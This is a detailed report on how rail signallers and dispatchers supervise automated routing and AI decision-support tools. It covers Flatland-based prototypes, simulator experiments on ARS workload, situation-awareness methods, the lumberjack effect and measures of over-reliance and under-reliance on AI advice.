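Exploration lets operators investigate the system and test their own ideas. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that operators of an electricity grid could enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. A rail dispatcher could similarly enter a different passing place and compare the resulting plan with the recommended ones.

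Animation here means prompting the operator to think or contribute, not moving graphics. For example, the software might alert the operator when it recommends something for the first time, or ask whether a recommendation fits with what the operator knows. Such prompts could reveal information missing from the software's data, such as a driver's report of a problem with a train. But they also take time, which a signaller may not have.

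Mirroring shows operators patterns in their own decisions. A dispatcher might learn that they hold freight trains longer than their colleagues do, or that they decide similar cases differently at the end of a shift. Mirroring would require the system to keep a record of each person's decisions. Staff could reasonably worry about who else might use this record, which would make them less willing to experiment.

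Of the four functions, only transparency and exploration directly help an operator examine the software, while animation and mirroring mainly concern the operator's own thinking. Leyli-abadi and colleagues illustrate all four with GridOptions, a tool used in an electricity control room to offer several plans for relieving overloaded lines. They say it mainly supports decision-making and does not directly address learning, trust or motivation. The four functions are therefore largely a proposal, even in this example.

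The framework also describes three ways to divide control. The AI can advise while a person carries out every action, both can decide and act, or the AI can act while a person directs it at a high level. In the last arrangement, operators ideally never need to intervene, but they must be able to take detailed control after a fault. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies here, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues list loss of skill among the risks for designers to reduce.

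### The prototypes

The prototype closest to live supervision of learning agents is a software repository from AI4REALNET. According to *T3.4 with HMI*, it adds a graphical interface to Flatland that lets a user make high-level decisions during a simulation. A controller trained by proximal policy optimisation, a common trial-and-error learning method, still makes the basic decisions.

This arrangement resembles a signaller supervising ARS, and it raises the same question of how long an instruction lasts. If the user tells a train to wait, the controller might move it at the next step unless the instruction stays in force. The repository is evidence that people can give instructions to learning agents during a run, but not that operators can supervise them well.

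InteractiveAI is a more general platform that the French research institute IRT SystemX developed with SNCF, the French national railway, and companies in aviation, telecoms and electricity. Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues describe the design process in *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (2026), which they wrote in 2024. They held separate workshops for the four industries, then looked for needs that all four shared. SNCF's example was a disruption caused by a passenger feeling unwell.

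The resulting screen has four main zones. Operators can look at an event and its context, follow a timeline, ask for recommendations, compare them and apply one, or enter a different solution. The assistant offers recommendations only when asked, to avoid interrupting someone who already knows what to do. But an operator who has not noticed a problem will not ask for help with it, so the event display still has to attract attention.

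The developers wanted one design for every industry, so they used the same words for different things. They replaced SNCF's "procedure" and "re-planning" with "solution", a word that also covered an electricity operator's response to an overload. After operators reviewed the design, the developers split the recommendation function into one for procedures and one for solutions. Operators apparently needed a distinction that the shared vocabulary had removed. A railway adopting the platform would have to check for other missing distinctions, such as between a late train and one that cannot move.

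The workshops showed whether operators found the scenarios realistic and the screen suitable, but did not measure how well anyone made decisions with the screen. In 2024 the team had not yet evaluated the final prototype with users. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) lists transfers of the technology to the grid operator RTE, the telecoms company Orange, Flatland, and enliteAI, an Austrian company that worked on Maze-Flatland. SNCF, which helped develop the platform, is not on that list.

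SNCF joined the project to produce a proof of concept for operators who face unusual situations under severe time pressure, according to the trade outlet ActuIA. *Cooperation between a human traffic manager and an AI assistant* presents an early version of an assistant that combines machine learning with an interface that helps railway traffic managers make decisions in critical situations. The developers evaluated it with users and reported preliminary results from small experiments. These results can help them improve the design but are weak evidence of how it would perform in a busy control room.

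Other researchers have built tools for studying agents' behaviour in completed runs. Agarwal, Wallner and colleagues (2022), in *Spatio-temporal Analysis of Multi-agent Scheduling Behaviors on Fixed-track Networks*, linked a timeline, a map and a graph of recorded Flatland runs. According to *Visual Analytics of Flatland Episodes*, the timeline has a row for each train and marks its movements, junctions, malfunctions and deadlocks. Bars at the end of each row compare the distance the train travelled with the shortest possible route. The map replays the run step by step, and selecting something in one view highlights it in the others.

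A row for each train works on a branching network, where a time-distance graph would need a separate chart for each line. But two trains in conflict don't appear as crossing lines, so the user has to find the location of the conflict on the map. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed members of the Flatland community about what they needed, then produced two versions with feedback from experts. They designed the tool for developers and competition evaluators, who have time to replay a run, and it does not let them control the trains.

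| Prototype | What it shows | What the user can change | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3.4-with-HMI | A running Flatland simulation | High-level decisions during the run | A software demonstration, not a user study |
| InteractiveAI | Events, their context, a timeline and recommendations | Which recommendation to apply, or a different solution | Design workshops with operators from four industries |
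| SNCF traffic-manager assistant | Support for decisions in critical situations | The operator's own decision | Preliminary results from small experiments |
| Agarwal's analysis tool | Train movements, paths, malfunctions and deadlocks in recorded runs | The trains, area or runs to examine | Interviews and expert feedback on two versions |

Agarwal's timeline shows what happened to the trains, but not the data their agents received. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues don't list a view of that data among InteractiveAI's functions either. enliteAI's interface comes closer to showing individual decisions. It lays out a run as a tree in which each block contains the action that leads to the next. This makes it easier to find the step where a run went wrong, but an action alone does not explain why the agent chose it.

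AI4REALNET plans to use InteractiveAI to measure operators' workload, trust and experience. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of the project's work up to September 2025, describes an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures. Some tests use software that deliberately causes failures or cyberattacks to see how quickly the system recovers. The summary includes no results from operators. Because trust and reliance can differ, the tests would also need to record what operators did when the agent was wrong.

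### Two trains and a passing loop

This example uses invented numbers. A single-track line connects two stations, West and East, with a passing loop in the middle. Each half of the line is 20 cells long, and trains cover one cell per step. Both stations have a spare platform. At step 0, train A should leave West and train B should leave East. They should pass in the loop at step 20 and reach their destinations at step 40.

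Train B breaks down at East just before departure, and the fault will last 30 steps. Train A leaves on time and reaches the loop at step 20. Its agent receives a tree observation covering the next 15 cells, together with a forecast that still assumes B left on time.

| At step 20 | Agent's observation | Operator's view |
|---|---|---|
| Train A | In the loop, on time | In the loop, on time |
| Track ahead of A | Clear for 15 cells | Clear for all 20 cells to East |
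| Train B | Forecast to be entering the loop | Standing at East |
| Malfunction | Missing | 10 of 30 steps remain |

The agent stops A to let B pass, which would be sensible if the forecast were correct. The operator can see that the forecast is wrong and has two reasonable responses.

One is to keep the passing place. B leaves East at step 30 and reaches the loop at step 50. A can then continue, and both trains arrive at step 70, each 30 steps late:

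total delay = 30 + 30 = 60 steps

The other is to move the passing place to East. A continues immediately and arrives on time at step 40. B is ready at step 30 but has to wait for A, so it leaves at step 40 and reaches West at step 80:

total delay = 0 + 40 = 40 steps

Moving the passing place saves 20 steps, but the saving depends on how long the fault lasts. For a fault of d steps, with d between 20 and 40, keeping the passing place causes 2d steps of delay in total and moving it causes 40. The two are equal at d = 20. If B's delay counts double, the totals become 3d and 80, and moving the passing place is better only if the fault lasts at least 27 steps. Revising the estimated length of the fault from 30 steps to 25 would then reverse the decision.

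The number of steps left in the fault could also mislead the operator. An operator who sees "10 steps remaining" might expect A to leave the loop in 10 steps, but A would wait for 30 because B still has to travel from East after the fault ends. The screen should therefore show when A can leave as well as when B will recover.

A screen for this decision could link the agent's observation, the trains, their routes and the malfunction in the following way:

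| Element | What appears when the operator selects A |
|---|---|
| Trains | A track diagram with A in the loop and B at East, and the lateness of each |
| Observation | The same diagram, with the last five cells before East shaded and a hollow symbol for B at the loop |
| Routes | A time-distance graph with solid lines for the current plan and dashed lines for the alternative |
| Malfunction | When B's fault began, when it should end, who gave the estimate, and when A could leave under each plan |

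The two symbols for B would probably be the most useful detail. A line joining the hollow symbol at the loop to the solid one at East would let the operator see immediately that the agent's forecast was wrong, without comparing two panels of numbers.

The controls should also reflect that the better response has two parts, sending A forward and holding B at East. If B left as soon as it recovered at step 30, it would meet A five steps later on the single track. In Flatland, they would deadlock. On a real line, the interlocking would block B's route, but the software might keep requesting one. A single "pass at East" command could send A and hold B together, so that the operator could not forget to hold B.

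### Causing a fault and responding to one

Causing a fault and reporting one need different controls, although a prototype may put both on the same screen. A researcher who presses a "malfunction" button in a simulator wants to cause a fault, but an operator would probably press a button with that label to report one.

| In a simulator | Nearest control in operation | What changes in operation |
|---|---|---|
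| Stop a train for 30 steps | Record a fault and hold other trains | The duration is an estimate that may change |
| Block a cell | Close a section of track | People may be working there, so reopening it needs confirmation |
| Override an agent's action | Hold a train or set its route by hand | A moving train needs enough distance to stop |
| Turn off a policy | Suspend automation in part of the area | The trains are still running and a signaller has to take over |

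The safest arrangement is to keep fault injection off the operational screen. A training mode that uses the same software should look obviously different and have no connection to the live railway.

When a section is closed, the interlocking has to prevent routes through it, and the agents must receive notice of the closure to plan around it. In Maze-Flatland, when a train deviates, the software plans the shortest path to the destination without taking obstacles into account. An agent like this could keep sending trains towards a closed section, where they would wait for a route that the interlocking would never set. The screen should confirm separately that the interlocking is blocking routes through the section and that the agents have received the closure.

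Holding a train is a smaller intervention, but it can delay other trains. In the passing-loop example, holding A for too long makes both trains late. The control should show the event that will end the hold, such as B reaching the loop. Before the operator confirms, the screen could also show the next train that the hold will delay.

Suspending the automation locally is the hardest of the three to design. Agents in Maze-Flatland use one another's observations, so removing one agent could leave a gap in the data its neighbours receive. The screen should list the trains that will change to manual control, mark the boundary of the suspended area, and show any routes already set. When the operator turns the automation back on, the agents need to start from the current positions and closures. Otherwise, they may follow plans the operator has since changed.

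### What raw observations can reveal

The passing-loop example supports showing operators an agent's observation, because the observation revealed that information about the malfunction was missing. Research on robots also supports this. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot System* (Bae, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) states that unexpected behaviour often arises because robots hold different information about themselves and each other. The paper's tool, MOSAIC Viewer, helps operators find those differences and trace their cause. Trains that exchange data could have the same problem.

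But an operator could not use the raw data. For each routing decision, Maze-Flatland's policy receives three lists of 53 numbers, or 159 in total. If all 80 trains were making such a decision at once, the screen would have to show 12,720 numbers. Designers would need to turn them into something like the shaded track diagram, and that translation could be wrong or leave something out.

Even a perfect translation would not reveal why the agent acted. In the example, A may have stopped because of the forecast for B, or because the agent had learned to stop in every passing loop, which usually worked in training. Both explanations fit the observation and the action, but correcting the forecast would fix the problem only if the first is right.

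An operator or engineer could test this by changing one item and running the policy again. If the agent sends A forward once the observation shows B at East, B's position affected the decision. If the agent still stops A, the missing data alone does not explain the decision. This is a use of exploration, and CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET has developed visual "what-if" tools. The result would apply only to the situation tested, and someone would still have to think of the right item to change. A complete observation could also give false reassurance, because an agent can receive all the relevant data and still choose badly.

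Another option is to use software whose decisions are easier to trace. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* argues that opaque learned models appeal less to railways, particularly when nobody can guarantee that their solutions will work in practice. In the system it describes, trains compare plans produced by an optimiser, and the paper says its researchers can identify how and why the system made each decision. An engineer could use a record of those reasons after an incident, but a signaller would need a much shorter version on screen.

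## Simulator experiments on how much to automate

Researchers have few results from operators on the prototypes for learning agents. ARS has been in service long enough that they can compare it with simpler automation in experiments with signallers who use it every day.

In an experiment that Balfe and colleagues published in 2015, six signallers each worked the same half-hour of traffic manually, with auto-routes and with ARS, which are the low, medium and high levels in their model of rail automation. All six were men from one large London signal box, with at least five years' experience there. They worked at the box's training simulator, which has the same keyboard, trackerball and number of screens as a real workstation.

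After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The signaller had to route trains around it and deal with the delays until the half-hour ended. Every two minutes, he rated his workload aloud on a nine-point scale designed for signallers. A researcher beside him recorded what he was doing, and the simulator scored the whole run against the timetable.

| | ARS | Auto-routes | Manual |
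|---|---|---|---|
| Mean workload before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Mean workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
| Increase | 1.92 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Mean performance score (%) | 84.83 | 81.83 | 75.17 |

Participants performed significantly better with either kind of automation than with manual working. The three-point difference between ARS and auto-routes was not statistically significant, although an experiment with six people could easily miss a real difference of that size. Two of the six did better with auto-routes than with ARS.

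ARS had a clearer advantage in consistency. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.94 with ARS, 5.00 with auto-routes and 3.97 with manual working. Balfe and colleagues suggest that automation evens out performance because it keeps setting routes in parts of the area the signaller isn't looking at. They also point out that manual scores may have been lower because setting every route takes time, not because the signallers made worse decisions. The simulator gave only one score per half-hour, so the scores don't show whether ARS helped more before or after the closure.

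### Two readings of the workload ratings

ARS was the easiest way to work throughout. Even after the closure, its average rating of 3.69 was lower than the rating for manual working on an undisturbed railway. ARS kept setting routes away from the closed platform, so the signaller could deal with the trains that needed attention.

But workload also rose most steeply with ARS, by nearly two points compared with about one in the other conditions. Balfe and colleagues relate this to "clumsy automation", which takes work away when there is little to do but helps less when there is a lot. Signallers using ARS had been doing very little before the platform closed, and then had to protect it, route trains around it by hand and catch up with what was happening elsewhere. Signallers working manually were already routing every train, so the closure changed their job less.

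Workload ratings rose by 1.92 points with ARS, from 1.77 to 3.69. The increase in points is a better measure than the ratio, because the scale's designers built it so that its steps would be comparable, while the ratio depends on where the scale starts. The scale starts at 1, and the rating with ARS is just over twice the rating without it. If the scale ran from 0 to 8 instead, the same ratings would be 0.77 and 2.69, more than a threefold increase.

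This affects Balfe and colleagues' argument that the ratings reflect mental as well as physical work. They compare a rise of "over 200%" in workload with a 178% rise in trackerball use under ARS, but the workload figure should be 108%, and the trackerball figure may contain the same error. Their other evidence is better. With manual working, signallers rated their workload higher after the closure even though they used the trackerball no more than before.

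ARS is the best of the three if the railway's concern is that signallers have too much to do. Auto-routes look better if the concern is a sudden change from monitoring to active work, and they are also simpler and probably cheaper. The experiment doesn't show how high workload with ARS would eventually have risen, because the run ended 15 minutes after the closure, when ratings were still climbing as delays built up.

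### Watching, intervening and placing reminders

The researchers recorded signallers as monitoring actively when they sat up and watched the screens, and passively when they sat back. Averaged over the two halves of each run, signallers sat back for about six minutes in every 15 with ARS, four with auto-routes and less than half a minute with manual working. Those using ARS sat up when the platform closed.

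Some signallers must have sat back much more than others, because the standard deviation for passive monitoring with ARS was about four and a half minutes. Posture is also a rough guide to attention, since signallers may follow the traffic closely while leaning back or look at the wrong junction while sitting upright. Balfe and colleagues think passive monitoring is useful because it lets signallers keep some awareness of what the automation is doing without much effort.

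Signallers intervened less as automation increased. In each 15 minutes, they used the trackerball for an average of 389 seconds with manual working, 185 with auto-routes and 108 with ARS. After the closure, however, the figures for auto-routes and ARS were similar.

Reminders were the exception, taking signallers 13.8 seconds in an average 15 minutes with ARS, compared with 2.9 seconds with auto-routes and 2.0 seconds with manual working. Signallers needed reminders to protect the closed platform in all three conditions, so most of the extra time probably went on stopping ARS from setting routes they didn't want. Signallers had described using reminders this way in interviews, but they did it more in this scenario than the researchers had expected.

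Fourteen seconds is not much work, but it is almost as long as the same signallers spent setting routes (15.7 seconds). The timing also matters, because to keep a train waiting the signaller has to act before ARS sets the route, whereas with manual working he can simply not set it. A single command to close a platform, which ARS would take into account when choosing routes, could remove some of this work when workload is rising fastest.

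### A disruption, but not a failure of the automation

Staff shortages at the signal box limited the sample to six signallers, all of whom already knew ARS well. Signallers elsewhere might use it differently, particularly on workstations where its timetable data is worse.

The closure always came in the second half, because delays would have continued after the platform reopened. The change in workload therefore includes any effect of having already worked for 15 minutes. This matters less for comparing ARS with the other conditions, since all three had the same sequence. The researchers also varied the order of the conditions and found no sign that practice improved performance. Average scores were 81% on the first and second runs and 79% on the third. But every run used the same scenario, so by the second run a signaller had good reason to expect the closure.

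Many real disruptions involve more telephone calls than this one did. If calls had taken half a signaller's attention, ARS might have helped more because it kept routing the other trains, or caused more trouble because nobody was watching it.

The experiment also tested a fault in the railway, not in ARS. The software kept running, and the signallers stepped in to force the right decisions. The researchers did not measure how often ARS would have been wrong without the signallers' intervention. If ARS had stopped, or kept setting plausible but wrong routes, the signallers would have faced a different problem.

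### How to find out what a signaller knows

Balfe and colleagues suspected that some of the extra workload with ARS came from rebuilding situation awareness after the closure, but they couldn't check this because they had not measured situation awareness. Researchers have several ways of measuring it, all of which are difficult to use in signalling.

One way to measure situation awareness is to freeze the simulator and ask questions. The best-known version is the situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT. A researcher might ask which train will leave next, then compare the answer with what was happening in the simulator. This gives a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But signallers usually have the answer in front of them while they work, so someone who can't remember a platform number may have had no reason to memorise it. Stopping the traffic also interrupts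 the work, and no one can do it on a live railway.

Asking questions while the work continues avoids freezing the simulation, and the time taken to answer can show whether the signaller knew where to look. But the questions compete with trains and telephone calls for the signaller's attention. They can also change the awareness they are meant to measure, because asking about a train at a junction draws attention to it.

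Ratings are easier to collect. Signallers can rate their own awareness afterwards, or an expert can watch and rate it. But signallers who have missed a conflict have no reason to rate themselves low. An expert mainly sees what signallers do, and with ARS they may do nothing for several minutes whether or not they understand the situation.

Eye tracking records where someone looks but not how they interpret what they see. On a British track diagram, a signaller could look at a late train's code without realising that the train was late. The thesis *The Future Railway Control Room* combines eye tracking with pop-up questions and questionnaires in a simulation that compares an existing and a new interface for Dutch controllers. If the methods agree, the result is more convincing than a result from any one method alone.

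### Dutch signallers and the questions they could not answer

In *Explicit or implicit situation awareness?*, Lo, Sehic and colleagues (2016) used frozen simulations to test Dutch signallers, who are known as train traffic controllers. They report results for nine signallers in a pilot study and 20 from another control centre in the main study. Dutch signallers supervise software that sets routes automatically, so the study is closer to ARS than most research on situation awareness is.

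Lo (2020) gives the details of the pilot in her thesis, *Gaming Simulation and Human Factors in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*. The pilot took place at Zwolle and used two scenarios, one with the 2013 timetable and one with the 2014 timetable. In each scenario, the researchers froze the simulator three times and asked seven or eight multiple-choice questions each time, 19 of which counted towards the score. The questions tested perception (for example, which track a particular train would arrive at), understanding (which train should leave first according to the plan) and anticipation (how many tracks would be free at 07:46).

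After each scenario, the signallers also rated their own awareness, and an expert who had watched them rated it too. To assess performance, the researchers measured punctuality, with three minutes as the limit for a delay, and counted unplanned stops at red signals. The delays were too mild for the signallers to think they needed to change much. They mostly watched the software, which switched itself off a few times when a delay passed a threshold.

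In both studies, signallers scored fairly low on the questions. More experienced signallers did worse than less experienced ones, and scores were lower for perception than for understanding. The lower perception scores are odd if understanding is built on perception, as Endsley's definition implies. Lo and colleagues conclude that the signallers had implicit situation awareness, meaning they could act on patterns they recognised without being able to report the facts behind them.

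This may be right, since experts in many jobs find it hard to explain what they know. But the results have simpler explanations too. The perception questions may have been harder, especially if they asked for details such as track numbers. Experienced signallers may remember less because they know where to find each fact on the screen. The researchers also treat a link between low scores and performance as a sign of implicit awareness, but if people who answer more questions correctly perform better, the ordinary explanation is that explicit knowledge helps.

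A good time-distance graph would save signallers from having to remember which trains are going to meet. If researchers hid the graph and asked about those trains, signallers who normally used it might score worse than those who had to work it out from a track diagram. When testing a new display, it would be fairer to leave the screen visible, time the answers, and include some questions about what the software will do next.

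Signallers also need awareness beyond their own workstations when trains cross from one signaller's area into another's. Lo, Sehic and Meijer (2019), in *Balancing organizational and academic research*, used simulations at ProRail, the Dutch infrastructure manager, to study team situation awareness together with the geographical design of signallers' workspaces. A freeze test of one signaller could miss that two neighbouring signallers expect the same train to take different routes.

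### When software drives the trains

Automation outside the control room can also add to a signaller's work. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of automatic train operation (ATO) for Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research programme. The simulation tested a version of ATO in which software drove the train while a driver supervised it.

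Thirteen signallers, seven drivers and six network controllers took part. Network controllers replan and cancel trains across several signallers' areas, which is roughly a dispatcher's job. Each team worked through two scenarios with present-day trains in the morning, then the same two with automatic driving after lunch. In the first scenario, several trains ran between six and ten minutes late. In the second, the police held a train at Schiphol Airport and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

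| Mean workload | Present-day trains | Automatic driving |
|---|---|---|
| Signallers, delays | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Signallers, disruption | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Dispatchers, delays | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Dispatchers, disruption | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Workload was significantly higher with automatic driving in the delay scenario, but not in the disruption scenario. The samples were small and incomplete. The figure for delays with automatic driving includes ratings from only nine of the 13 signallers. Signallers' trust in automation fell over the day from 3.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale.

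Workload increased in the afternoon, although practice should have made the work easier. When asked whether knowing the scenarios had helped, the signallers gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, which makes the increase harder to dismiss. However, only five of them knew the area in real life, and bugs in the simulator may have added to the work.

Dressler and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the increase. When a Dutch train is late, the signaller normally changes the time at which its route will be set and leaves the planned times alone. Automatic driving follows the planned times, so somebody has to change them, and this became the dispatchers' job. The simulator's traffic management system didn't detect conflicts or suggest solutions, so the dispatchers had no added support for this work.

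Technical problems stopped the researchers from analysing how well the trains ran, and they did not measure situation awareness. They also stress that the system was at an early stage. Their result is therefore a reason to change the control room's software and procedures before introducing automatic driving, but it is weak evidence of how a finished system would affect signallers. It also shows why the level of automation at one workstation isn't enough to predict workload.

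### Whether more automation makes recovery harder

Research in other fields has looked more directly at what happens when automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, supported the "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls), in which more automation improves performance while it works but makes taking over harder when it stops.

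The analysis used a measure called Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. For every pair of conditions in an experiment, one asks whether the more automated one also did better. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Three conditions form three pairs. If performance was better with more automation in all three pairs, tau would be 1. If it was better in two pairs and worse in the third, tau would be (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A negative value means that more automation went with lower scores.

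| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These values show the direction and consistency of the effects, not their size. The researchers ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, so a small difference in a large experiment could count for more than a large difference in a small one.

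The effect was stronger in six experiments where automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In those, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over by hand. The second figure is less certain than its size suggests because it comes from at most six experiments. But the distinction between analysing and choosing is relevant to signalling, because ARS chooses between trains and auto-routes do not. If the finding applies to railways, signallers using ARS should have more trouble than those using auto-routes when the automation suddenly stops.

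The main dispute is whether this finding applies. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments included participants other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another, with air traffic controllers, was the only one of the four to measure how well people took over manually, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, where more automation made no difference to routine performance or workload and was associated with better situation awareness.

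The coding of these studies is somewhat debatable. The meta-analysis gives the air traffic experiment a tau of zero for routine performance too, but according to Balfe and colleagues, the experiment found that automation helped when it identified every conflict correctly.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the trade-off did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), that the study could not settle the question.

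The disagreement is hard to resolve because experts are scarce. Balfe and colleagues struggled to recruit six signallers, and a small experiment that finds no effect among experts can't rule one out. Many students are available, but they can learn only a simple task in a few hours, so even a large effect among them may be weak evidence about someone who has run the same junction for ten years.

The 2015 signalling experiment does not decide between the two sides. Performance was best and workload lowest with ARS, which fits the first half of the lumberjack effect, but ARS never stopped, so the second half went untested. A railway could test it fairly easily by switching ARS off without warning in a training simulator and measuring how long the signaller takes to notice and how much delay builds up before he has the area under control. Auto-routes would need the same test. Some failures may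 also be easier to notice than others. If ARS stopped, trains would begin to queue at red signals, but a wrong route would appear as a white line on the diagram, just as a correct one does.

Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection, that "levels" may be the wrong way to describe automation in complex work. They cite airlines that gave up fixed levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways. Signallers do something similar. After the platform closed in the ARS condition, they routed some trains by hand while ARS routed others, and used reminders to restrict ARS in places. This condition was labelled "high automation", but for a train heading towards the closed platform it was close to manual working. At that moment, the signaller needed to know which trains ARS still controlled.

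## Experiments on how suggestions are shown and when operators rely on them

In the 2015 signalling experiment, ARS acted by itself and signallers worked around it. A dispatcher who receives advice instead has to judge each suggestion before acting on it, and can over-rely by following bad advice or under-rely by rejecting good advice.

A railway that introduces an assistant will probably count how often dispatchers accept its suggestions, because the software can log that automatically. That count can hide both mistakes. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad (the numbers are invented):

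| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 75 | 64 |
| Good advice rejected (under-reliance) | 5 | 16 |
| Bad advice followed (over-reliance) | 5 | 16 |
| Bad advice rejected | 15 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |

A makes 10 mistakes and B makes 32. B would have done better by accepting everything, which would have caused only 20.

An acceptance rate mixes up how well people tell good advice from bad with how readily they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses two measures that separate these. Its participants judged whether a theme was present in a piece of text, but the formulas also work for advice. Let H be the share of good advice that a dispatcher follows, F the share of bad advice that they follow, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

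sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Dispatcher A follows 94% of the good advice and 25% of the bad, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.2. Dispatcher B follows 80% of both, which gives a sensitivity of zero. The criterion is negative for both dispatchers, so both lean towards accepting advice.

### Trust, agreement and correct rejection

Many studies of advice measure trust or agreement, which are easier to measure than sensitivity. Trust reported in a questionnaire may not match reliance. Agreement means that the final decision matches the advice, which also happens when the operator would have made the same decision alone. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) separated agreement from use of the advice. Participants looking for traffic lights in blurred images were told to press a "Use AI Answer" button only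 if the AI had helped them. This method depends on participants knowing what influenced them.

Correct rejection is the hardest to measure, because researchers have to include advice they know is bad. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) measured it with 108 people, who each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered alone first, then again with advice from an AI that was right 77.5% of the time.

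| First answer → later answer | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right → wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong → right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong → wrong | 281 | 264 |

Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment under-relied on AI advice at least as often as they over-relied on it, relative to the opportunities for each, although the researchers conclude that people rely on AI too much. When the advice was right and their first answer was wrong, participants still ended with a wrong answer in 281 of 481 cases (58%). When the advice was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 right first answers (46%). Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but participants would have scored 77.5% by accepting all the advice.

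### The gap in rail research

No published experiment seems to have compared ways of showing advice to rail dispatchers or signallers and counted how often they rejected bad suggestions. The AI4REALNET summary described earlier does not report such an experiment. Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026), in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching*, used Flatland to test a method for advising dispatchers, but state that their evidence includes no user studies.

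The closest rail research is about whether people use a tool at all. Charles (2014) used interviews, observations and questionnaires to study signallers' use of Train Graph, a support tool already installed in one area of the British network. Signallers' trust in the tool affected whether they found it useful and easy to use, which affected whether they used it. Even daily use of such a tool does not show that signallers would notice its mistakes.

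The evidence has to come from other control rooms and from ships. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decisions in railways, air traffic control and electricity grids, and found railways and air traffic the most alike. But air traffic research also often concerns acceptance. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) examined how expertise affects workload, acceptance and intention to use the system. Those outcomes would help predict whether controllers adopt a tool, but not whether they would catch a bad instruction from it.

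### One recommendation or several options

A single recommendation is quick to read and accept. It could increase over-reliance, because the operator doesn't have to think of an alternative. It could also increase under-reliance, because an operator who objects to one detail may have to reject the whole plan. The German assistant's accept-or-reject design has both risks.

Evaluative AI is an attempt to reduce both. The term comes from work by Tim Miller in 2023, and it means software that gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the operator. For the two trains and the passing loop discussed earlier, the screen might show this:

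| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in the loop | Both trains share the delay, 30 steps each | Total delay is 60 steps |
| Pass at East | Total delay is 40 steps, and A is on time | B is 40 steps late, and the saving shrinks if the fault ends early |

A dispatcher who has just heard from the maintenance team that the fault is nearly fixed can see immediately which option this affects. With only a recommendation to pass at East, the dispatcher would have to work out why the news matters.

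GridOptions, the electricity tool mentioned earlier, is the main example from a working control room. The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses it to prevent overloaded lines, which can lead to a blackout if one failure causes another. Operators can often relieve a line by switching equipment in substations so that electricity takes a different path, which avoids paying a power station to change its output. There are far too many combinations of switches for a person to try them all. According to *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024), the software calculates the resulting flows very quickly and searches for a varied set of plans, some of which relieve the lines better while others are simpler to carry out.

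Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Everyone completed 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The eight operators' trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. Three of them then used GridOptions freely while the researchers recorded them. These three rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero.

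A workload of zero is hard to take literally, since the recordings show a sequence of 20 steps. The researchers had chosen two of the three operators because they did best on the earlier tasks. More importantly for reliance, the test had no version with a single recommendation, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test situations where the AI gives a worse solution. They also expect that stress could change the results. The claim that evaluative AI reduces over-reliance and under-reliance therefore remains a design argument, even for its best-known control-room example.

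Using GridOptions takes time and attention. Operators first read a summary of the expected situation, find the overloaded hours and open a detailed table. They then add the proposed plans and repeat these steps for them, before opening a drawing of the switches. This is reasonable for a system that looks up to 24 hours ahead, but a signaller at Blackfriars with three minutes to choose between two trains could not do it. In rail, the approach seems better suited to a dispatcher replanning an evening's service after a line has closed, when there are many possible plans and some time to compare them.

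### Advice before or after the operator forms a view

If advice appears first, the operator may look only for reasons to agree with it. Deciding before seeing the advice gives the operator something to compare it with, so bad advice should be easier to notice. But people can become attached to their first answer and reject good advice, and deciding twice takes longer.

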